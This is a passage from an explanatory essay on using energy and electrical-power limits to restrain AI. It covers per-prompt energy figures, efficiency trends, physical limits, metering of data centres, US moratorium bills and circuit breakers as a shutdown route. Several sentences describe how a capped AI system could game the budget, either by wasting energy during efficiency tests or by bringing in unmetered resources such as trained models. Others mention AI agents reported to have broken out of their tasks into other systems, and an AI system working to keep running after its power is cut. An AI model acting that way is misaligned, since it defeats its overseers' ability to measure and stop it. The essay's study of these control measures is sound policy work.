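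| Prompt | Energy | How many 100 kWh covers |
|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini prompt, May 2024 | 7.9 Wh | 12,600 |
| Median Gemini prompt, May 2025 | 0.24 Wh | 417,000 |
| Median query in Microsoft's study | 0.31 Wh | 323,000 |
| Free chatbot message, 2026, with development | 0.6 Wh | 167,000 |
| Hausfather's average agent prompt, 2026 | 150 Wh | 670 |

The agent figure is uncertain by a factor of about two either way, because Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, doesn't publish its energy use per token. Other users' sessions also typically use much less energy. The Climate Brink cites an estimate of 41 watt-hours for a median session, compared with about 600 for Hausfather's.

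To see what this does to a fixed cap, suppose the energy for a given task falls by a factor r each year. After t years the cap allows rᵗ times as much work. Genewein and colleagues put the yearly gain from better algorithms for running models at about threefold, which they consider conservative. With r = 3,

3 × 3 × 3 = 27

so after three years the same 100 kWh allows 27 times as much. If it covered 417,000 prompts at the start, it would cover about 11 million at the end. Better chips come on top of this. By Hausfather's comparison, the newest data-centre chips, at their lowest numerical precision, use about a quarter of the energy per operation of chips from three years earlier. Together the two gains would allow about 100 times as much work.

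To keep the cap's meaning, an operator has to lower it as AI systems need less energy for the same work. If that energy falls threefold a year, a 100 kWh cap becomes 33 kWh after one year, 11 after two and 3.7 after three. The rate is hard to choose. Prices are easy to look up but exaggerate the fall in energy use. Litowitz and colleagues report that the price of reaching a fixed test score fell from $60 to $0.06 per million tokens between late 2021 and late 2024, partly because competition squeezed profit margins. The operator could get a more accurate rate by running the same set of test tasks every few months and metering the electricity. But the result would apply only to the tasks in the set, and a system that stands to gain a larger budget could waste energy during the test.

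A shrinking cap is also wrong for physical work. The chemistry of smelting aluminium takes roughly 6,000 of the 14,000 kWh used per tonne, so no smelter of the present kind can become even three times as efficient. An AI system that runs machines therefore needs a budget for motors and heaters that is separate from its computing budget and doesn't shrink with it.

At Hausfather's rate of use, 100 kWh, enough to answer hundreds of thousands of chat prompts, would last less than five weeks. Users will meanwhile press operators to raise the cap, in the same years that AI systems become able to do more with each kilowatt-hour.

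### How far efficiency could still rise

If present machines were close to a physical limit, the loosening would soon stop by itself. Litowitz and colleagues estimate how close they are. They assume that producing one token involves at least 12 bits, a working figure between the 4 or so bits of information in a typical token of English and the 16.6 needed to pick one token out of 100,000. Multiplying by the Landauer bound gives

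12 × 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻²⁰ J

A present-day model uses about 1.8 joules per token, which is 5 × 10¹⁹ times the minimum. If efficiency tripled every year, models would reach this minimum in 41 years.

Most of this gap comes from the amount of calculation. A logic gate on a modern chip releases between a thousand and a million times the Landauer bound each time it switches, and one token takes about 10¹² arithmetic operations, each of which switches many gates. The 12-bit floor excludes this arithmetic and would apply equally to a device that picked tokens at random, so nobody knows whether a machine that writes sensible answers could get near it. If each operation has to erase very roughly 100 bits, the floor for the present way of calculating is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ joules per token. Present hardware uses about six million times that, so it would take about 14 years to reach this floor if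 efficiency improved threefold a year. Going much below it would require models that need far fewer operations, or reversible computing.

Litowitz and colleagues use their estimates to calculate a "question budget", the number of questions AI can answer with a given supply of energy. They take a high projection for US AI electricity use in 2028, 326 billion kWh, and assume that efficiency stays at its 2024 level. If a short question and its answer take 100 tokens, that is enough for about 2,200 questions per day for every person on Earth. At 1,000 tokens, it is enough for about 225. The oracle's 100 kWh would be enough for two million short questions.

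### Learning and control per joule

A cap would be easier to set if operators could measure how much a system achieves per joule, on a scale that applies to any machine. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) proposes two such measures, one for learning and one for control.

learning per joule = I(W₂; Z | W₁) / E

Z stands for whatever distinguishes the agent's environment from the others it might have been in. W₁ and W₂ are the agent's internal state before and after it learns, and E is the energy it uses. The numerator is the number of bits about Z that the agent has gained. Suppose a robot enters one of 1,024 equally likely mazes and uses 5 joules to work out which one it is in. It has gained 10 bits, or 2 bits per joule.

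control per joule = I(A; O) / (average energy of A)

A is a series of actions and O is what the agent observes afterwards. The measure is the highest ratio that any choice of actions could achieve. An agent that can reliably bring about any one of N distinguishable results has log₂ N bits of control. A motor that moves a set of railway points can set the route to either of two tracks, so it has one bit of control, and at 2,000 joules per move it scores 0.0005 bits per joule. A toy railway whose points take 2 joules per move scores a thousand times higher. The measure depends on how many results an agent can choose between and not on what those results are, so an operator can't use it to decide which systems need a tight cap.

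Takahashi and Hayashi insist that every such figure state its accounting boundary, and they show why with a small construction. An agent receives a memory of n bits from outside, already set to zero. It copies Z into this memory by flipping each memory bit where the matching bit of Z is a 1. Flipping the same bits again would undo the copy, so the operation is reversible, and the agent can make the heat released arbitrarily small by working slowly enough. The agent gains up to n bits using almost no energy, so its score has no upper limit.

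The missing energy went into clearing the memory, which happened outside the boundary. Once the boundary includes that step and the agent has to reuse its memory, learning can't exceed about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule of heat released, the reciprocal of the Landauer bound. A capped AI system can exploit the same gap by bringing in things far more valuable than blank memory, such as a trained model, a search index or a calculation done on a customer's machine. The energy used to produce them isn't metered, so the system looks more efficient than it is.

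Measuring control raises a similar problem, because an agent that waits while the world changes by itself can appear to have influenced events without using energy. Takahashi and Hayashi therefore recommend either counting all the energy used during the test, including idle time, or defining "doing nothing" and reporting the idle energy separately. They also recommend reporting the time taken, since a machine that approaches the physical limit may be too slow to be useful.

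The worked example compares two versions of Pythia, a public language model, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The larger one predicts text better and saves about 0.45 bits per token, or 450 million bits over a billion tokens of test text. Training it took an estimated 4.4 billion joules more, so the extra training yielded about 0.1 bits per joule, which is more than 10²¹ times below the physical limit. The result also depends on the length of the test, and with ten billion tokens the same two models would score 1 bit per joule. The figure is useful for comparing models on one agreed test, but it is not the general scale that a universal cap would need.

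### A cap derived from physics alone

Some people would like a numerical limit that no future invention could loosen. The entropy limit was proposed in the hope of providing something like this, because a system's entropy production limits how many steps of a search it can have carried out, whatever technology it runs on. Its proposer conceded that this limit is many orders of magnitude above what present computers achieve.

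The oracle is limited to 10²⁹ steps, the same number as for guessing an encryption key. At the minimum of 3.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per token, 100 kWh allows about 10²⁸ tokens. According to Litowitz and colleagues, Google's models were processing about 980 trillion tokens a month in mid-2025. At that rate, processing 10²⁸ tokens would take them about 900 billion years.

A workable budget has to come from measuring the actual machine at its actual job, and operators have to measure again whenever they change the hardware or the software. Setting the budget low enough to restrain even a perfectly efficient machine doesn't help. A page of English carries at least 2,000 bits, so a budget that limited a perfectly efficient machine to one page would be about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules. A present-day model would use 300 million billion times that much energy on its first token.

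## What a limit on electrical power can do in practice

An operator or a government can meter a machine, a building or an industry and limit the electricity it draws, even though physics alone gives no useful universal budget. Such a limit follows the meter rule, so it doesn't count energy used or released by the trucks, triggers and helpers that an AI system may set in motion. The limit is usually set in watts, so in practice it bounds how much computing can run at once on given hardware.

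### From megawatts to chips to operations

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimates the power needs of a cluster of AI chips by multiplication:

site power = power per chip × number of chips × overhead

The overhead covers everything on the site besides the chips. For each watt that the chips use, the rest of the server uses about 0.53 watts. Network switches and storage add 14% to the server's total, and cooling and electrical losses add about 40% to the new total. Epoch AI derives these factors from recent NVIDIA equipment and surveys of data centres. The whole site therefore uses 1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4, or about 2.4, times as much power as the chips, and Epoch AI uses 2.5 as a working figure.

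A site running at a limit of 20 megawatts would use the oracle's 100 kWh every 18 seconds. Its operator could fill it with Rubin chips, NVIDIA's current design.

1. A Rubin chip draws very roughly 2 kilowatts at full load. With overhead, that is 5 kilowatts.
2. 20,000 kilowatts divided by 5 gives 4,000 chips. NVIDIA sells them in racks of 72, so this is about 56 racks.
3. Each chip can do about 1.75 × 10¹⁶ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, according to CUDO Compute's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, a page by a company that rents out computing.
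4. The site can therefore do up to 4,000 × 1.75 × 10¹⁶ = 7 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.

The result depends heavily on the chip. The H100, which NVIDIA introduced in 2022, draws 700 watts and does about 2 × 10¹⁵ such operations a second. The same 20 megawatts would run about 11,400 H100s, which together would have a third of the total computing power of the Rubin chips.

Analysts often convert all chips into "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s with the same peak performance. The 4,000 Rubin chips come to about 35,000 H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's AI chips, which total 15 million H100-equivalents, need over 10 gigawatts. As a rough check, 20 megawatts would support at most 30,000 H100-equivalents at that ratio. This is somewhat lower than 35,000, as one would expect, because the world's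 stock includes older chips.

A limit of this size would be a serious obstacle to training the largest models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projects that the largest training run could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years. A run that took such a cluster three months would take the 20-megawatt site about 18 years. But an operator could spread the run over about 70 such sites if the connections between them were fast enough. The limit would therefore have to apply to the combined power of all of an operator's sites.

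The limit does much less to restrict what a trained model can do. At the 0.24 watt-hours that Google measured for a typical text prompt, the site could answer about 83 million prompts an hour. Halving its power would halve that number and slow large campaigns, such as a search for software flaws by thousands of copies of a model. But a single reply could still order a truck or start a bank run.

### What an inspector learns from a meter

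Drawing 13 megawatts is normal for a site built for 20, since average use is typically 60% to 80% of capacity, according to Epoch AI. If inspectors know which chips are inside, they can use the power reading to set an upper bound on how much computing is going on. They can also use a reading to detect a false declaration. If the operator has declared 4,000 Rubin chips and the site draws 30 megawatts, there must be other equipment there.

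A site's electricity reading doesn't set a lower bound on how much computing it does, because chips and cooling systems use electricity even when they are mostly idle. Two sites with similar readings could therefore be doing very different amounts of computing. *From Chips to Grids*, a report from the European think tank interface, puts typical utilisation at 30% to 40% in clusters with many customers. It criticises European monitoring for recording total electricity use and building efficiency but not how intensively operators use their chips.

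Total power use doesn't reveal what the chips are computing. The same 13 megawatts could go into training a new model, answering patients' questions or looking for ways into a bank's computers. Readings taken many times a second can help distinguish training from answering questions. In a large training run, thousands of chips pause and restart together, so power use swings up and down, whereas demand from people asking questions rises and falls with the time of day. But operators can smooth out the swings with batteries or filler calculations, and they have an innocent reason to do so because the swings strain the grid. An inspector needs the operator's records to find out which model is running and for whom. The inspector can then check those records against the meter, which might show, for example, that a cluster was busy on a night when it was logged as idle.

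A meter on the grid connection does not measure electricity that the operator generates on site, so a power limit needs a meter on the supply to the servers. A California bill, AB 1577, would partly close this gap. According to the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, the bill would require monthly reports of total energy use, waste heat and on-site generation as a condition for permits.

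Large sites are hard to hide because their cooling equipment is visible from above. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how researchers outside the companies use satellite images, permits and company statements to estimate a site's power and computing capacity. The 96 AI sites Epoch AI covers have a combined capacity of 19.6 gigawatts, an average of about 200 megawatts each. Researchers could not find a few racks in an ordinary office building this way.

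### The American bills of 2026

On 25 March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). It would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres across the United States. A site would count as an AI data centre in either of two cases:

- The operator uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale". The bill attaches no number to that phrase.
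- Its rated capacity or peak load exceeds 20 megawatts, and its design either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack or brings liquid coolant to the hardware.

Conventional data centres run at about 10 to 25 megawatts, according to NCSL, the association of US state legislatures, so total power alone would not distinguish them from AI sites. It is mainly the rack test that distinguishes them, because a rack of 72 Rubin chips needs well over 100 kilowatts.

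The 20-megawatt threshold determines which sites the bill covers, but no provision limits how much electricity a site may use. An existing 1,000-megawatt site could keep running at full power. The bill also does not define "upgrading". If replacing H100s with Rubin chips did not count as upgrading, operators could triple the computing at their existing sites without drawing more power.

Safety comes first among the bill's stated aims, though it has many others. The findings at the start quote warnings from AI researchers and executives about lost jobs and human extinction, and calls for a pause in development. The moratorium would last until Congress had passed laws that did the following, and had expressly ended it:

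- require the federal government to approve AI products before release, on grounds that include "the future of humanity"
- prevent AI from displacing workers and share the wealth it creates
- ensure that new AI data centres do not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies, that they create union jobs, and that local communities can reject them

In the meantime, the Department of Energy would publish a report every three months on each site's energy use, water use and heat output, and would have the power to inspect sites and demand documents. This reporting may be more useful for safety than the 20-megawatt figure, because it would create a public record of where the large machines are.

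Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's companion bill in the U.S. House, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), has the same threshold and conditions. Neither bill is likely to pass. Daly (2026) reported in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* that most lawmakers in both parties had rejected the idea.

The Limits to AI Act comes from the Center for the Advancement of the Steady State Economy (CASSE). In Resilience's *Beyond a moratorium* (2026), Kirsten Stade presents it as a way to limit the threats AI poses to people and nature. Her reasons include recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of their assigned tasks and got into other computer systems, as well as data centres' electricity and water use, noise and air pollution. She writes that the largest data centre in 2010 could draw 0.1 gigawatts, and that some can now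 draw 2 gigawatts. CASSE campaigns against economic growth, so it would have reason to limit AI's energy use even if AI were perfectly safe. Its support is therefore weak evidence that such a limit would make AI safer.

The data-centre bill that has got furthest, the Ratepayer Protection Act, would charge AI data centres for the grid upgrades they require, but it would not limit how much power a company could draw once it paid. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 417 votes to 3, as Hale (2026) reported in September in *Bill to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades*. Senator Martin Heinrich then blocked an attempt to pass it quickly in the Senate, according to International Business Times' *The House Passed a Bill To Curb The Cost* (2026).

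Measures that protect household bills can work against safety measures. Daly reports that Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and other companies have promised the White House that they will build or buy new power generation for their data centres, which should help other customers. But where the new generators are on the companies' own land, a grid operator can see and switch off less of the data centres' power.

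### Electricity as one safety measure among several

The safety case for regulating AI's electricity starts from the fact that a model is easy to copy and a chip is fairly easy to smuggle, while a site that draws hundreds of megawatts needs land, transformers, cooling and usually permission to connect to the grid. Each of these requirements gives public authorities a chance to ask questions before the site opens. The case does not depend on finding the right number of kilowatt-hours.

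A regulator could make a grid connection conditional on the operator disclosing who the main customers are, whether the site will train the most advanced models, and how staff would shut it down. The electricity company would wait for a qualified agency to approve the site, much as it waits for an electrical inspection before connecting a new building, so it would not have to judge whether a model was safe. Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public utility, already treats one kind of computing differently. Cryptocurrency miners there have their own tariff and must cut their use almost to nothing at short notice, for up to 300 hours a year, when the grid is under strain.

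A person can also stop a site by opening a circuit breaker by hand, even if the software that normally controls the machines has failed or come under the control of an AI system. To keep running, the system would then have to deal with fuel supplies, generators and technicians as well as software, which would give people more time to notice. This is a good reason to have a breaker, but it can stop the system only while the system depends on a site that people can identify.

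Supporters of such measures concede that the measures have large gaps. Electricity comes from far more places than advanced chips do. An operator can install gas turbines or batteries, divide the work among many small sites, or describe AI work as ordinary cloud computing. If dangerous systems eventually run on a few efficient machines, their electricity use will not stand out.

On-site generation is already common. *AI is going to run out of power* (Horton, 2026) describes the Colossus data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, which have run on dozens of portable gas turbines. A shutdown order sent only to the local grid company would leave such turbines running.

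Cutting the power can also do harm. The building that houses an AI system may run hospital records or payment systems, and a sudden stop may destroy the evidence of what went wrong. A government with legal authority to demand customer lists or disconnect a site could use it to spy on its opponents or silence them. These problems call for limits on that authority and a written plan, made in advance, of which machines can stop safely, but they don't justify having no breaker.

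### Building abroad and doing more per watt

Opponents of a moratorium say it would hand the lead in AI to other countries. Senator John Fetterman, whom Daly quotes, agreed with a description of it as a "surrender flag" to China. The Senate bill partly addresses this concern by banning the export of computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. The ban would make it hard for American companies to move abroad with American chips, but it would not affect chips already abroad or those that Chinese companies such as Huawei make themselves.

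Electricity supply limits where companies could go. Epoch AI (2025) calculates that 30 gigawatts is about 5% of the average load on the US grid and 2.5% of China's, but 90% of the UK's, so only a few countries could host several of the largest sites. A US limit would leave China free to build, but a limit that both countries enforced would cover much of the world's capacity for very large clusters. The strength of this objection depends mostly on whether the two countries could agree and whether either could verify the other's compliance.

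Efficiency is a harder problem, because a power limit increases the incentive to improve it. Chips are improving quickly. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates that a Rubin chip performs about 3.5 times as many operations per second as NVIDIA's previous generation, though it also draws more power. Cooling alone has often taken 30% to 35% of a data centre's power, but MUFG (2026), a bank, expects computing and related equipment to take more than 90% in new data centres. If 90% of the power in the 20-megawatt example reached that equipment, the site could run about 5,200 Rubin chips instead of 4,000. Models also need less energy for a given task each year.

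Greater efficiency helps if the limit is meant to protect household bills or the climate, because a site that does three times as much computing with the same electricity puts no extra load on the grid. But the same gain makes the limit three times looser if the aim is to restrain what AI systems can do.

The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank that generally opposes restrictions on technology, objects to limiting electricity use for its own sake. It argues that consumption becomes a policy problem only when it causes a specific failure, such as higher household costs, an unreliable grid or environmental damage, and that targeting consumption penalises scale instead of harm. This is persuasive for bills and pollution, since governments can charge for those directly. It is less persuasive for the risks of very capable models, because it may be too late to act once a failure appears,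 and scale is one of the few things a regulator can measure beforehand.

### How far power already limits AI

AI companies already face a limit on power that nobody designed. Horton cites a projection that American AI data centres will grow from 5 gigawatts in 2025 to 50 by 2030. At that pace, they would reach 500 gigawatts by 2035 and need more electricity than all American customers buy today. But according to Bloomberg figures that Horton quotes, builders had started on only a third of the 12 gigawatts of large sites planned for 2026.

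The main difficulty may be the queue to connect to the grid rather than generating the electricity, as Gillett (2026) argues in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*. Before a data centre or power station can connect, the grid operator has to study how it will change the flow of power and which lines need strengthening. The median wait for a power station rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023. Gillett blames the rules, which serve applicants in order of arrival and give no credit to those willing to meet their own power needs for short periods.

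Horton thinks that waiting for equipment would delay companies even if they avoided the grid. Solar panels and batteries are quick to make and could power a 100-megawatt site. A 1,000-megawatt site needs high-voltage transformers, which manufacturers build to order and have recently taken five years or more to deliver. Large gas turbines also often take more than five years to arrive. The manufacturers hesitate to expand because they remember the early 2000s, when demand for new power stations collapsed and ABB, one of the largest transformer makers, had to close factories.

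If Gillett is right, governments could loosen the limit within a year or two by changing the queue rules, whereas Horton's view implies that it will last until someone builds more transformer factories. Both could be right about different sites.

The shortage of electrical power delays growth more than it caps it. Going from 5 to 50 gigawatts in five years means growing by 58% a year. At that rate, having only half the expected power in 2030 would set the industry back by about 18 months, and more efficient chips would make up some of the lost computing. The shortage also favours whoever joined the queue for a grid connection first or can pay for turbines, whether they use the power safely or dangerously.

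Governments may themselves come to choose which uses of AI get power. In June 2026 Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said that AI would probably soon be able to do more than the power supply allows, and that societies might have to choose between breakthroughs in health and in other fields such as defence (Stan, 2026, *Bank of England governor warns AI may need to be rationed*). A government could carry out part of such a plan by allotting megawatts to particular sites. But inspectors would have to examine the work itself to keep a site that received power for medical research from using it for something else.
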